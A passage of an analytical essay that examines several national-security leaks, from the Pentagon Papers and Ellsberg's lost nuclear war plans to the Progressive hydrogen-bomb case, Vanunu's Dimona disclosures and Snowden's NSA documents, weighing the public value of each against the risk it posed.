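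Justices Hugo Black and William Douglas thought the First Amendment's protection of the press ruled out such orders altogether. William Brennan would allow one only if the government proved that publication would "inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause something like danger to a troopship already at sea. He added that suppressing information that would set off a nuclear holocaust might be justified even in peacetime, but the government had not alleged anything of the kind.

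Potter Stewart, joined by Byron White, asked whether disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. He was convinced the government was right to want some of the documents kept secret, but he could not say that any of them met this test. Thurgood Marshall pointed out that Congress had refused to give presidents the power Nixon was asking for, and thought the courts should not grant it.

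The three dissenters complained that the courts had only days to consider thousands of pages. One of them, John Marshall Harlan, thought judges should defer to the government once they knew that the matter concerned foreign relations and that the Secretary of State or Defense had personally concluded that disclosure would cause irreparable harm.

Most of the majority's examples were secrets that are dangerous only briefly, such as a ship's position. A weapon design fits these tests badly because it may do no harm until someone has spent years building the weapon, so the damage could be irreparable without being immediate. The Court did not have to address that problem because the Papers contained no weapon design.

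The Court also did not rule that Ellsberg had been entitled to leak. White warned that the government could still prosecute newspapers for what they published. According to Altschuler's *Pentagon Papers* (2009), the Justice Department considered charging newspapers and individual reporters but decided against it.

### The collapse of the prosecution

A grand jury indicted Ellsberg for theft and espionage just before the Supreme Court ruled. He eventually faced twelve charges and a possible 115 years in prison. While he awaited trial, the Plumbers, a unit Nixon's staff had set up to stop leaks, broke into the office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist to look for damaging records.

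The trial began in Los Angeles in January 1973. In April prosecutors told the judge, Matthew Byrne, about the break-in. It also emerged that the FBI had illegally recorded Ellsberg's conversations, and that Byrne himself had met a senior Nixon aide during the trial to discuss becoming director of the FBI. On 11 May Byrne said that these events had "incurably infected the prosecution" and dismissed the charges against Ellsberg and Russo, so no jury ever decided whether Ellsberg had committed a crime.

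Two of the Plumbers had meanwhile planned the Watergate burglary, and Nixon resigned in 1974 over his attempts to cover up the White House's part in it. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Papers had little or no effect on the rest of the Vietnam War, so Ellsberg did not get what he most wanted. Their effect on public trust was larger. Kitrosser, in *What If Daniel Ellsberg Hadn't Bothered?* (2011), argues that Americans learned from them to doubt presidents who ask for trust based on secret facts. Nixon's chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, anticipated this the day after the first article, when he told Nixon that it badly hurt the "implicit infallibility of presidents".

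### The lost nuclear papers

Ellsberg had also worked on plans for nuclear war, and he thought these were the secrets the public most needed to know. According to Restricted Data, a blog about nuclear secrecy, he regarded the Pentagon Papers as only a preview of what he would release. In *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), quoted by Mal Warwick on Books, he writes that between autumn 1969 and August 1970 he copied everything in his Top Secret safe at RAND, "perhaps fifteen thousand pages in all". The Pentagon Papers made up fewer than half of those pages.

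The other documents included plans for fighting an all-out nuclear war, which Ellsberg had written for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces. According to Undark, he made a "tactical judgment" to release the Vietnam papers first, because people were dying in that war at the time. He expected one or more trials over them and planned to publish the nuclear papers afterwards.

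Ellsberg gave the nuclear papers to his brother Harry, who hid them in a compost heap. When the FBI began poking at the heap, Harry moved them to a rubbish dump and buried them under an old iron stove to mark the place. Tropical Storm Doria hit that summer and scattered the dump down a hillside, Ellsberg said in an interview carried by Boise State Public Radio (2023). The search lasted a year, according to the Foresight Institute's *Nuclear Risks*, but nobody found the papers.

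Graff (2018), in *Daniel Ellsberg's 'Doomday Machine'*, points out that Ellsberg kept all this secret until his book came out. Ellsberg is the main source for what the papers contained. He wrote the book from his own notes, later research and files that the government had since declassified.

Much of the book describes what officials did. President Eisenhower, for example, had secretly given some military commanders authority to use nuclear weapons if they lost contact with Washington. Americans who believed that only the president could start a nuclear war were wrong, and Congress could have acted if it had known. The Soviet Union could also have used the information, perhaps by deciding to attack those commanders or their communications first. But it would also have learned that destroying Washington would not prevent retaliation, which is a reason not to attack at all.

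War plans are riskier to publish. They show what a government is prepared to do, including how many cities it would destroy, but an enemy could also use a list of targets and timings to decide what to move, hide or defend. Publishing the plans would not let anyone build or operate an American weapon, so it would not transfer a capability. The United States could also have changed its plans, although rewriting a nuclear war plan takes time and the country would have been more exposed until it finished.

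Some nuclear secrets both reveal an institution's conduct and contain a usable technical detail. In a talk summarised by the Foresight Institute, Ellsberg said that engineers had developed locks to prevent unauthorised launches, but that the Air Force ordered all the codes set to 00000000. Reporting this exposes alarming carelessness but also discloses the code. Someone could have reported only that the codes were trivially easy to guess, though a clever reader might then have guessed them. The code would have been useful only to someone who could already reach the launch equipment.

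The nuclear papers were therefore probably more like evidence of government conduct than like the material Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviets, though more dangerous to release than the Pentagon Papers. Ellsberg could have withheld the targets and still shown that Eisenhower had delegated authority. His handling of the negotiation volumes suggests that he would have held some material back, but he lost the nuclear papers before he had to choose.

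Ellsberg lost the documents in a way that could have exposed American war plans. Anyone who searched the compost heap or the dump could have found them, and after the storm they might have been lying in the road. Someone who removes dangerous documents has to guard them as well as the institution did, and an individual hiding from the FBI can hardly do that.

Ellsberg escaped punishment for leaking the Pentagon Papers, but according to *Unplugging the Doomsday Machine*, an interview with him, he suspected that he might still have been in prison if the nuclear papers had also come out.

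### Whether he was entitled to decide

The main objection to Ellsberg is that nobody had given him the right to make these decisions. Voters elect a president, who is responsible for national security and can lose office for getting it wrong. Stewart voted for the newspapers but thought the Constitution made the executive responsible for keeping its secrets. Chief Justice Warren Burger, who dissented, could hardly believe that the Times had not reported the stolen documents in its possession to the authorities, a duty he said rests on "taxi drivers, Justices, and the New York Times".

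In his essay on secrecy, Ellsberg writes that a Harvard professor asked the incoming students in 1974 how many admired what Ellsberg had done. Almost all raised their hands, but very few did when the professor asked how many would hire him. Ellsberg understood their reluctance, since he had shown that he would follow his own conscience over his superiors' orders, and others who followed his example with equally good intentions might have worse judgment.

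Ellsberg gave several reasons for leaking the papers. He had promised to keep secrets before he knew what they were, and he had sworn to support the Constitution. Once he learned that officials were deceiving Congress about a war, he could not keep both commitments, and he thought the oath came first. He had tried most of the other options. He also thought leaks were much too rare. By his estimate, governments hide something bad enough to justify a leak on this scale every couple of years, but he could count only two such leaks in forty years, his own and the WikiLeaks releases of 2010.

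Ellsberg's claim about harm goes too far. He says the prosecution searched for two years without finding a line that could convince a judge or jury that he had damaged national security, and he concludes that none of the material deserved to be secret. But the trial ended before a verdict, and White, who had examined the most sensitive documents, was confident that publishing them would do substantial damage. The later evidence supports the more modest claim that the government greatly exaggerated the danger.

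Ellsberg's wife, Patricia, asked him why he was so sure that he was right and the senators were wrong. He said that he could not be sure, but that he was the only one who had read the documents and had to rely on his own judgment. Almost any leaker could say the same, including Hall and Fuchs. But Ellsberg's readers could look at the evidence and decide that he was wrong about the war, while Hall gave the American public no such choice about the bomb.

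Ellsberg thought some secrecy was legitimate. He proposed reforms under which most leakers would face only penalties at work, such as losing their jobs. He would keep criminal penalties for disclosing nuclear weapons data, communications intelligence and the identities of secret agents, but give immunity to people who reveal what they reasonably judge to be crimes. Weapons data is the clearest example of a capability. War plans are not on his list, so under his rules someone who leaked the nuclear papers would have risked prison only if the papers contained information in a protected category.

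## The Progressive's hydrogen bomb article and Mordechai Vanunu

Howard Morland and Mordechai Vanunu both gave technical information about nuclear weapons to the press for political reasons. Morland, an American freelance writer, wanted to attack nuclear secrecy, so he wrote an article for *The Progressive*, a small left-wing magazine, explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Vanunu, a technician at Israel's nuclear centre near Dimona, told a British newspaper about a weapons programme that his government would not acknowledge, and supplied photographs.

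Ellsberg told Morland that weapon designs should stay secret, but he called Vanunu "the preeminent hero of the nuclear era", according to Jewish Currents' *The Nuclear Whistle-Blower*. The two opinions are consistent because Vanunu used technical detail to prove a hidden fact, while the technical detail itself was Morland's message.

### How Morland worked out the design

Morland had no security clearance, so he was not an insider. He had taken five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry as part of an economics degree. Over six months he read encyclopedia articles, textbooks and technical papers, interviewed scientists, and toured weapons factories with permission from the Department of Energy, which ran them. Kirkus Reviews called this "an extraordinary feat of investigative reporting" in a review of his 1981 book about the affair. Some of the people he spoke to may have given him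 classified information, by accident or on purpose.

In February 1979 the magazine's managing editor sent the article to the department and asked it to verify the technical details, according to the findings of fact in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). Officials replied that a significant portion was secret. They did not want to stop the whole article, and offered to help rewrite the secret parts so that the magazine could publish it. On 7 March the magazine told them it would print the article unless a court intervened, and the government sued the next day.

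### Restricted data

The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which creates a category of secrets called restricted data. The category covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on producing "special nuclear material" such as plutonium, and on using that material to generate energy. Data stays in the category until the government declassifies it.

Lawyers call restricted data "born secret" because it is secret from the moment anyone creates it, whereas most government secrets become secret only when an official classifies them. On the government's reading, the law protected what Quist calls an objective secret, so it applied to Morland even though he had worked the secret out without ever seeing a classified document.

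The Act forbids anyone to "communicate, transmit, or disclose" restricted data with reason to believe the data will be used to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage. James Goodale, the *New York Times*'s chief lawyer during the Pentagon Papers case, argued in the *New York Law Journal* that national security laws usually distinguish "communicate" from "publish". The government had tried to equate the two words in 1971 and lost. Robert Warren, the federal judge in the case against *The Progressive*, decided that the Act did cover publishing in a magazine.

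### Why Warren stopped the article

In late March 1979 Warren granted a preliminary injunction that barred the magazine from printing the secret parts while the case continued. The Supreme Court had refused to stop publication of the Pentagon Papers eight years earlier, so he had to explain why this case was different. Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, gave three reasons. The Pentagon Papers were a history of events that were three to twenty years old. The government had offered no good reason in 1971 to think that they affected national security, beyond causing embarrassment. The most important difference, in his view, was that a specific statute prohibited the disclosure in this case.

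The second reason is overstated, because Justice White was confident that publishing the Pentagon Papers would do substantial damage and still voted for the newspapers. The third is stronger, because Congress had explicitly allowed the government to seek injunctions to protect restricted data, whereas in 1971 Justice Marshall objected that Congress had refused to give presidents the power Nixon wanted. Even Alexander Bickel, who argued the Times's case in 1971, told the court that he would draw the line at the hydrogen bomb.

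Warren did not think the article would let just anyone make a weapon. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement," he wrote, because it takes a large industry and skilled scientists. But he thought the article could help a medium-sized country move faster by steering it away from blind alleys. As an example, he cited French physicists working on the nuclear chain reaction in the late 1930s. Their equation did not fully account for neutrons from one fission causing further fissions, and no nuclear physicist noticed the mistake for about a year. Warren measured the harm by the time saved, as historians do with Fuchs and Hall.

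The experts disagreed about how much of the article was already public. Hans Bethe said in a sworn statement for the government that the published literature did not contain the article's main ideas. Theodore Postol, who worked at Argonne, a government laboratory, swore on the magazine's behalf that any competent physicist could derive them from an encyclopedia article. Ray Kidder, who designed nuclear weapons at the Livermore laboratory, also supported the magazine.

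Kidder thought Bethe had signed his statement without seeing all the relevant information, and the two men argued about it in private letters. Morland reports in *The 1979 Bethe–Kidder Correspondence* that Kidder believes Bethe conceded the point in the last letter, a cryptic handwritten note. Neither Kidder nor Morland is neutral on this. Warren relied on written statements, without having the experts cross-examined, and concluded that the article contained ideas vital to the bomb that he could not find in public sources.

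He based his decision largely on the "disparity of risk". He reasoned that wrongly stopping the magazine would damage press freedom but could be corrected later, while wrongly letting it publish "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

This is a good reason to give extra weight to irreversible harm. But Warren did not estimate how likely the harm was, and without an estimate, the same argument would justify stopping almost anything that might help a country build a bomb. The government claimed only that publication would substantially increase the risk of hydrogen bombs spreading, or spreading sooner. Warren found that this met the Supreme Court's standard of direct, immediate and irreparable damage, although a country would have needed years to build the weapon.

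### Why the government dropped the case

Before issuing the injunction, Warren offered both sides mediation, as the Federation of American Scientists had suggested. A panel of two weapons scientists, two media representatives and a lawyer or retired judge would have ten days to help them agree on cuts to the article. The magazine refused. Its lawyer said its First Amendment rights were not negotiable, according to The Press' *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb* (1979), and Warren said he was disappointed. Much of the American press wanted the magazine to back down. The Washington Post urged it to forget about publishing, and many editors feared that a defeat in the higher courts would weaken press freedom for everyone.

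Over the next six months the secret came out in other ways. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a report on the shelves of the Los Alamos library that contained detailed information on hydrogen bomb design. Officials had declassified it by mistake, and Warren ruled in June that this did not put it in the public domain. Then Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby, described his own design in a letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. The Madison Press Connection, a Wisconsin newspaper, printed the letter on 16 September.

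The government then dropped the case, saying the injunction no longer had anything to protect. On 1 October, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit ended the appeal in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) with a one-word ruling, "Dismissed". *The Progressive* published the article in November, and the Justice Department announced the following year that it would not prosecute anyone.

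No higher court reviewed Warren's reasoning. Parker (2009) writes in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* that the opinion still serves as a precedent for judges dealing with classified information. Other courts may find it persuasive, but they do not have to follow a district judge's opinion.

The lawsuit also helped reveal the secret it was meant to protect. Without it, foreign weapons scientists would have had only an amateur's guess in a magazine with a circulation of about 40,000. Scientists at Argonne complained to a senator that the government's court statements had in effect confirmed the guess, which nobody could have done from unclassified sources. Warren also wrote in his published findings that the article was more accurate and detailed than anything in the public literature. An institution that tries to suppress a technical claim may therefore reveal more than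 the person who made it.

### Whether Morland needed to publish the design

In *The H-Bomb Secret*, Morland admitted that his information might conceivably help India, Israel, Pakistan or South Africa. He printed the details mainly to show that secrecy itself was harmful, especially the power of a few "experts" to put subjects off limits. He also thought the details might be essential for understanding nuclear policy. In his later book, which Kirkus Reviews quotes, he said he had wanted to show people "a real, substantial, solid, mechanical bomb, not a mere idea".

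Warren found "no plausible reason why the public needs to know the technical details" to debate nuclear weapons. He was mostly right. Voters can decide whether they want more bombs by looking at what the bombs cost, how many there are and what they do to cities. The article included some vivid facts of this kind that don't tell anyone how to make a bomb, such as that a complete one-megaton bomb would fit under a bed.

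Morland also had better evidence that officials were abusing secrecy. In October 1978 he had persuaded Representative Ronald Dellums to send the Department of Energy questions about plutonium production, and the department classified the questions. Officials had put a subject off limits to an elected legislator, and publicising that would not have helped anyone build a weapon.

Morland's best reason for printing the design was to prove that there was no real secret left. Printing it was the simplest way to show that an amateur could work out how the bomb functions. But by early March he had a safer kind of proof, because officials had told the magazine that his article contained secret data. He could have published it with those parts blacked out and cited the officials' response as evidence that the government had classified the work of a man with an economics degree.

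The magazine would answer that accepting the cuts meant accepting the government's right to make them. To contest that right, Morland did need the design, because publishing it was an act of defiance. Defying a law one thinks unjust can be admirable, but here any resulting risk would have fallen largely on other people.

Morland's argument also depended on how hard the design was to work out, which he could not establish before publishing. Printing it would do little harm if it was easy, but if it was hard, secrecy was working and printing the design would give away something valuable. His own success did not prove that it was easy, since he had toured American weapons factories and talked to the people who worked there, which a foreign weapons programme could not easily do.

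It is hard to say what the article achieved. Morland thought it contributed to a wave of anti-nuclear activism that led to the closure of Rocky Flats, a weapons plant near Denver. But the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station happened in the same week as Warren's decision and alarmed far more people. In 1981, a hostile reviewer of Morland's book in The Christian Science Monitor doubted that Morland had done more good than harm. The harm is uncertain too, because nobody has shown that any country used the article to build a bomb.

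### Vanunu's photographs

Vanunu had authorised access to a nuclear weapons programme that his government was hiding. Israel said that it would not be the first country to introduce nuclear weapons into the Middle East, and it neither confirmed nor denied having any. From 1977, Vanunu worked in Machon 2, an underground plant at Dimona that separated plutonium for bombs from used reactor fuel. On two nights in September 1985, he took about sixty photographs of the plant with a camera he had smuggled in. He left the job that autumn and later went to Sydney, where he told his story to Peter Hounam, a reporter for the Sunday Times of London.

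In Eurozine's *Mordechai Vanunu*, Hounam recalls that Vanunu was alarmed by how many weapons Israel was making and how advanced they were. He also objected that the Israeli public and parliament knew nothing about them. At his trial, he said he had wanted to force the government to bring the programme under closer scrutiny, according to court records reported by the news agency JTA.

Money also played some part. Oscar Guerrero, a freelance journalist whom Vanunu met in Australia, told him the story might be worth up to $1 million, and Vanunu later wrote that he had planned to share his payment with the Anglican Church there. But in prison he refused to promise never to speak about Dimona, and was denied parole as a result. Greed is a hard way to explain that refusal, so he was probably mostly a principled insider.

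### Using technical detail as proof

The Sunday Times had been embarrassed three years earlier when it published extracts from forged Hitler diaries, and it checked Vanunu's account carefully. *Revealed* (Hounam, 1986) describes how the newspaper's reporters questioned him for four weeks. One of them went to Israel and found people who recognised Vanunu. Theodore Taylor, who had designed American nuclear weapons, studied the photographs and a transcript of the interviews. Frank Barnaby, a physicist who had worked at Britain's nuclear weapons laboratory, questioned Vanunu in person and looked for scientific mistakes in his account.

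Vanunu gave exact figures for how fast material flowed through each stage of the plant, and Barnaby found them accurate. An impostor could have said that Israel had a secret bomb factory, since many people already suspected it, but would have found it much harder to invent figures that agreed with each other, with the photographs and with the physics.

The experts used the same figures to estimate the size of the arsenal. The flow rates showed that the plant produced enough plutonium for about ten bombs a year. Hounam reported that the factory had been working for twenty years, which at that rate gives 200 bombs, the top of the newspaper's range of 100 to 200. Another estimate put plutonium production about a quarter lower, which gives about 150 bombs. The plant was making more plutonium than a reactor of Dimona's stated size could supply, so the newspaper concluded that Israel had increased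 the reactor's power to several times the original level.

This method counts plutonium rather than warheads, and it assumes that the plant ran steadily and that Israel put nearly all the plutonium into bombs, so the true number in 1986 may have been lower. Jewish Currents gives a more recent range for the arsenal that starts at 80. The newspaper's claim that Israel had almost certainly begun making hydrogen bombs was less well supported. Vanunu had helped produce materials, some of which have uses in such weapons, but he gave no specific evidence that Israel was assembling hydrogen bombs.

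Even so, Vanunu changed what outsiders could reasonably believe. MERIP's *Recipe for an Israeli Nuclear Arsenal* (1986) cites a survey in which only 4 percent of respondents thought Israel had no nuclear weapons, so few people were surprised that the arsenal existed. The surprise was its size, which the newspaper estimated at ten times the previous figure. *Israel's nuclear ambiguity* notes that earlier reports, unlike this one, had not come from an identifiable source. Taylor said there "should no longer be any doubt" that Israel was a nuclear power.

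Vanunu's technical detail was therefore useful mainly to the people checking his story. Once Taylor and Barnaby were satisfied, readers needed only the experts' conclusions and perhaps a few photographs, so the newspaper could have left out every flow rate without weakening the story. Morland could not have reserved his technical detail for experts in this way. Everyone knew that the United States had hydrogen bombs, so his design was not evidence of anything hidden, and it was what he most wanted to publish.

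Restricting the detail to a few people works only if they keep it safe, and Guerrero did not. He reportedly went to the Israeli consulate in Sydney, offered to help track down a traitor, and handed over rough copies of four photographs. He also sold the story to a rival British newspaper. The Sunday Times had been careful with its experts, but it had no control over Guerrero, who had brought it the story.

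### What Vanunu was convicted of

On 30 September 1986, five days before the story appeared, agents of Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, lured Vanunu from London to Rome, drugged him and took him to Israel by sea. A Jerusalem court tried him behind closed doors and in March 1988 convicted him of aiding the enemy in wartime, and of collecting and passing on secret information with intent to harm the state's security. The wartime charge was possible because Israel was technically still at war with most Arab countries, as the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Peace Group Voices ‘Profound Shock’ at Vanunu Spy Conviction* explains.

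The judges sentenced Vanunu to 18 years. They took into account his full cooperation and the time he had already spent in solitary confinement, according to JTA's *Vanunu Sentenced to 18 Years for Treason, Espionage*. He went on to spend more than 11 years in solitary.

On appeal, Vanunu's lawyer, Avigdor Feldman, argued that telling a newspaper could not be espionage or treason because Vanunu had not given the information to an enemy. Israel's Supreme Court rejected the appeal, as JTA's *High Court Rejects Vanunu's Appeal, Will Decide on Publishing Decision* reports. Hounam had made a similar point at the trial, testifying that Vanunu had put the facts in front of everyone, including Israelis, and would have been arrested for anything he tried in Israel.

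Feldman's argument is good evidence about Vanunu's purpose, because someone working for Iraq or Syria would have had no reason to tell Israeli voters as well. But if the Sunday Times had printed instructions for building a weapon, every hostile government would have had them too. Whether Vanunu helped an enemy therefore depends less on whom he told than on what his information allowed readers to do.

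### Whether he gave away usable secrets

Vanunu's supporters say his information had little technical value. When Vanunu challenged the restrictions Israel placed on him after his release in 2004, Barnaby told the court that Vanunu had only an elementary grasp of nuclear physics and engineering. Secrecy News' *Physicists Speak Up for Mordechai Vanunu* (2004) quotes Barnaby's statement that Vanunu knew what a technician would know "and no more". Barnaby added that Israel would have changed its weapon designs considerably since 1985. Joseph Rotblat, who had left the Manhattan Project in 1944, also told the court that hardly any physicist outside Israel thought Vanunu was still a threat.

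This seems to conflict with Barnaby's 1986 statement to the Sunday Times that Vanunu "knew the details of the techniques", but the two statements can both be true. Someone who runs a plant knows its readings and procedures, which are enough to show what it produces, yet he may still be unable to design the plant or the bomb. Knowing how a successful plant runs would be useful to a weapons programme that is struggling to separate plutonium, but it is much less than Fuchs gave the Soviet Union.

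Israeli officials told the court in 2004 that Vanunu still had secrets he had not disclosed and wanted to release them. The Supreme Court accepted this and kept the restrictions, VOA reported. The ruling concerned what he had not yet said, so it does not show that anyone could use what the Sunday Times published, although it is sometimes taken as proof that he was dangerous. If the officials were right, he had kept some sensitive information out of the press in 1986, whether or not he meant to.

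The most plausible military danger was that Vanunu's disclosure would help someone attack Dimona. He had revealed what the bomb factory did and that it lay under a little-used building. Israel had bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981, so an attack on a nuclear site was a realistic possibility. In this respect his disclosure resembled Ellsberg's lost war plans, which might have exposed American forces without letting anyone copy their weapons. Hounam argued at the trial that the story had not weakened Israel and had perhaps made it stronger, presumably because enemies who know about an arsenal are more likely to fear it. He was defending his own source, but the argument is reasonable.

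Vanunu's disclosure is best described as mixed, but mostly about conduct. He told Israelis what their government had built without their knowledge, and he needed the technical material to make them believe it. The Arms Control Association (2004) says the disclosure undermined Israel's policy of nuclear ambiguity, but Israel did not abandon the policy. Hounam wrote in 2004 that Dimona was still producing plutonium and had probably made enough since 1986 for at least another 100 weapons.

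Few Israelis joined the campaign on Vanunu's behalf, and many still regard him as a traitor. Forty years after his abduction, Israel still bars him from leaving the country or speaking to foreigners, according to Xanthe Hall's *40 years later* (2026).

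## Edward Snowden and the NSA surveillance programs

Edward Snowden was a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government. In 2013 he gave journalists secret documents that showed what the agency was doing. According to one of those journalists, he had also taken documents that explained in detail how the agency did it, but he did not want anyone to publish them. Unlike Mordechai Vanunu, who had photographed a single plant he knew well, Snowden copied so much that he had probably not read all of it.

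### The telephone records

The first story, published in the Guardian on 5 June 2013, reported on one court order that required a Verizon company to give the NSA, every day, records of all calls on its network with at least one end in the United States, including local calls. The government then acknowledged that it was collecting records from other telephone companies too.

These records contained metadata about each call, such as the two numbers, its time and length, and its route through the network, but not what anyone said. In *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015), the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit pointed out that metadata can still reveal a great deal. A call to a hotline, for example, may show that someone is suicidal, addicted or reporting a crime.

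Medine (2014), in *Statement of David Medine*, explained to Congress how the NSA used the telephone records. He chaired the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes. The NSA kept the records in a central database for five years. An analyst's search started from a "seed", a telephone number that one of 22 designated officials had reasonable grounds to link to terrorism. The first "hop" found every number in contact with the seed, the second found every number in contact with those, and the third repeated the step. If each number had 100 contacts, three hops from one seed could reach about a million numbers.

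The NSA began collecting phone records in late 2001 on the president's authority alone. In May 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret and usually hears only from the government, approved the programme under Section 215 of the Patriot Act. Section 215 let the FBI obtain business records if they were "relevant to an authorized investigation". The government argued that everyone's records were relevant because analysts could find the few useful ones only by searching a complete collection. It compared the court's orders to grand jury subpoenas, which can also demand large numbers of documents to find a few that matter.

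Americans could not have learned from reading the law that the NSA was collecting their phone records in bulk. No judge wrote an opinion explaining why Section 215 allowed the programme until August 2013, more than seven years after the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court first approved it and two months after Snowden's leak.

### What the board, the courts and Congress concluded

The oversight board concluded in January 2014 that Section 215 did not authorise the programme. The records had no connection to any specific investigation when the NSA collected them, and calling all of them relevant left the word with no limits. The law also covered records a company already had, not new ones it would have to hand over every day, and it allowed the FBI, not the NSA, to obtain them.

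The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years, the programme had arguably helped identify only one previously unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack. But Medine told Congress that the board had seen no sign of bad faith, and that the NSA's breaches of the rules were generally unintentional. The board recommended ending the programme. Two of its five members disagreed with some of its analysis and with two of its twelve recommendations.

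In May 2015 the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit also ruled that Section 215 did not authorise the programme. A judge reviewing a grand jury subpoena assesses the relevance of the records by comparing them with the subject of a particular investigation, but the government had not named an investigation. It was collecting records to search later if a need arose, and the judges called this idea of relevance "unprecedented and unwarranted". They did not decide whether the programme violated the Constitution.

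The leaked order had made this lawsuit possible. People who sue the government have to show that it has harmed them, which is difficult when the harm is secret. Earlier in 2013 the Supreme Court had rejected a challenge to another surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was monitoring them. The American Civil Liberties Union was a Verizon customer, so it could cite the order as evidence, and it sued six days after the Guardian's story.

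President Barack Obama had already limited searches to two hops and required a judge to approve each seed. A reform bill stalled in the Senate in November 2014, but in June 2015 Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, which largely ended bulk collection. Lawfare (2015) reported that the appeals court declined to stop collection during the transition period, which lasted until 29 November.

Public officials had defended the programme by citing the case of Basaaly Moalin and three other men convicted of supporting al-Shabaab, a Somali militant group. In September 2020 another federal appeals court ruled in that case that the programme had violated the surveillance statute and might well have been unconstitutional (Hanna, 2020, *Metadata Collection Violated FISA, Ninth Circuit Rules*). The court upheld the convictions because the telephone records had not tainted the evidence at trial. The judges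 added that if officials had given the impression that the records were key to the wiretap on Moalin, that impression did not match the classified file. The four men had learned about the collection only after their trial, when officials responded to the leak.

After the leak let lawyers challenge the programme in open court, two appeals courts found that it broke the law. Before the leak, a sensible official could have believed it was legal. The surveillance court renewed it 41 times, and even after the leak, in December 2013, a federal trial judge in New York upheld it. Exposing the programme is a clear example of a conduct disclosure that let others hold an institution to account.

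### The journalists and the blueprints

Snowden gave archives of documents to four journalists: Laura Poitras, Glenn Greenwald, Ewen MacAskill and Barton Gellman. He did not post anything online himself. The journalists and their editors chose what to publish and often consulted officials first. When the Washington Post published parts of the secret intelligence budget in August 2013, for example, it left out some details after officials raised concerns about sources and methods.

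In an interview in Rio de Janeiro on 14 July 2013, Greenwald said that Snowden had "literally thousands of documents" that amounted to an instruction manual for the NSA. The Moscow Times' *Snowden Has 'Blueprints' to NSA, Journalist Says* (2013) reported that Greenwald thought a reader could use them to evade the agency's surveillance "or replicate it", and that he said Snowden had insisted they not become public.

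Helping someone evade the NSA's surveillance harms the agency but does not transfer a capability, as helping someone replicate it would. Greenwald was a lawyer and columnist, not an engineer, and he may have overestimated how much the documents would help a rival agency, which would still have needed the NSA's money, staff and access to American companies. But if he was even partly right, Snowden had taken material that could help others replicate the NSA's surveillance, although he meant to publish only evidence of the agency's conduct.

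In Dawn's *Journalist*, Greenwald says Snowden had to take documents "that included very sensitive, detailed blueprints" to prove he was telling the truth.

Greenwald also suggested that Snowden was using the unpublished material as protection. He told an Argentine newspaper that if anything happened to Snowden, "all the information will be revealed", according to DW's *'More damaging' info withheld* (2013). According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Snowden revelations*, Greenwald then said the arrangement was "more nuanced than that" and was meant only to deter the United States from killing Snowden.

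Wanting to stay alive is understandable, but this arrangement is hard to reconcile with a principled decision to keep the blueprints secret. If they were too dangerous to publish while Snowden was alive, they would have been just as dangerous after his death. The threat could deter the government only if someone was prepared to carry it out. The account of the arrangement comes from Greenwald, and it is unclear how it would have worked.

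### The House committee's case against Snowden

The House Intelligence Committee, which oversees the intelligence agencies, studied the leak for two years. All its members, Republican and Democratic, endorsed the resulting report, *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures*, in September 2016. The report's main charge is that Snowden removed about 1.5 million documents, and that the vast majority concerned military, defence and intelligence programmes that would interest America's adversaries and had nothing to do with programmes affecting individual privacy.

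According to the committee, Snowden collected the files with wget and DownThemAll, two ordinary tools for downloading in bulk. If an internal website numbered its pages, he could write a short script to fetch them all in order. The tools did not filter for material about privacy or civil liberties.

Snowden used his privileges as a systems administrator to search colleagues' personal network drives. He persuaded several colleagues to give him their login credentials, and one of them later lost their security clearance and resigned. In March 2013 he took a new job supporting a unit that helped defend military networks against foreign hackers, including Russian and Chinese hackers, and removed many documents that the job gave him access to.

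The House Intelligence Committee said the leaks had caused the United States to lose intelligence sources that had saved American lives, and that repairing the damage had already cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The Defense Department reviewed all 1.5 million documents and by June 2016 had identified 13 high-risk issues. Eight concerned military capabilities, and the committee warned that American troops would be in greater danger in a future war if Russia or China had the information.

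Copying the files created a danger even if nobody published them. Snowden flew to Hong Kong in May 2013 and on to Moscow on 23 June. The committee cited a senior member of the Russian parliament who said in 2016 that Snowden "did share intelligence" with Russia. It also reported that he had been in contact with Russian intelligence services since he arrived. Even if Snowden was loyal, a foreign intelligence service might steal the files from him or from a journalist, or pressure him to hand them over.

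Critics also object that many of the published stories were about spying on foreigners, which is the NSA's job. Schneier (2014), in *New Snowden Interview in Wired*, highlights one example. Snowden said that in 2012, NSA hackers trying to break into a core router at a major Syrian internet provider disabled it by mistake and caused an internet blackout. Syria was in a civil war, and few Americans would object to their government spying there.

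The story revealed a target and a general method, but not the hacking tool itself. It still concerned the agency's conduct, since the public might reasonably want to know that an American agency had accidentally cut people off from the internet. But Snowden was repeating what an intelligence officer had told him, and the story had little to do with Americans' privacy.

The committee also argued that Snowden was not a whistleblower. It found no evidence that he had raised concerns about surveillance with any oversight official, and said he could have come to the committee itself, anonymously if he feared retaliation. It questioned his motives as well. Snowden had said his breaking point was the March 2013 testimony of James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, who told the Senate that the NSA did not knowingly collect data on millions of Americans. But his mass downloads began in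 July 2012, a few weeks after his managers reprimanded him over an angry email.

### Replies to the committee

Gellman attacked the committee's summary in The Century Foundation's *House Intelligence Committee's Terrible, Horrible, Bad Snowden Report*. He was one of the four journalists, so he was defending his own work as well as his source. He accepted that the leaks had done some damage but thought they had done much more good.

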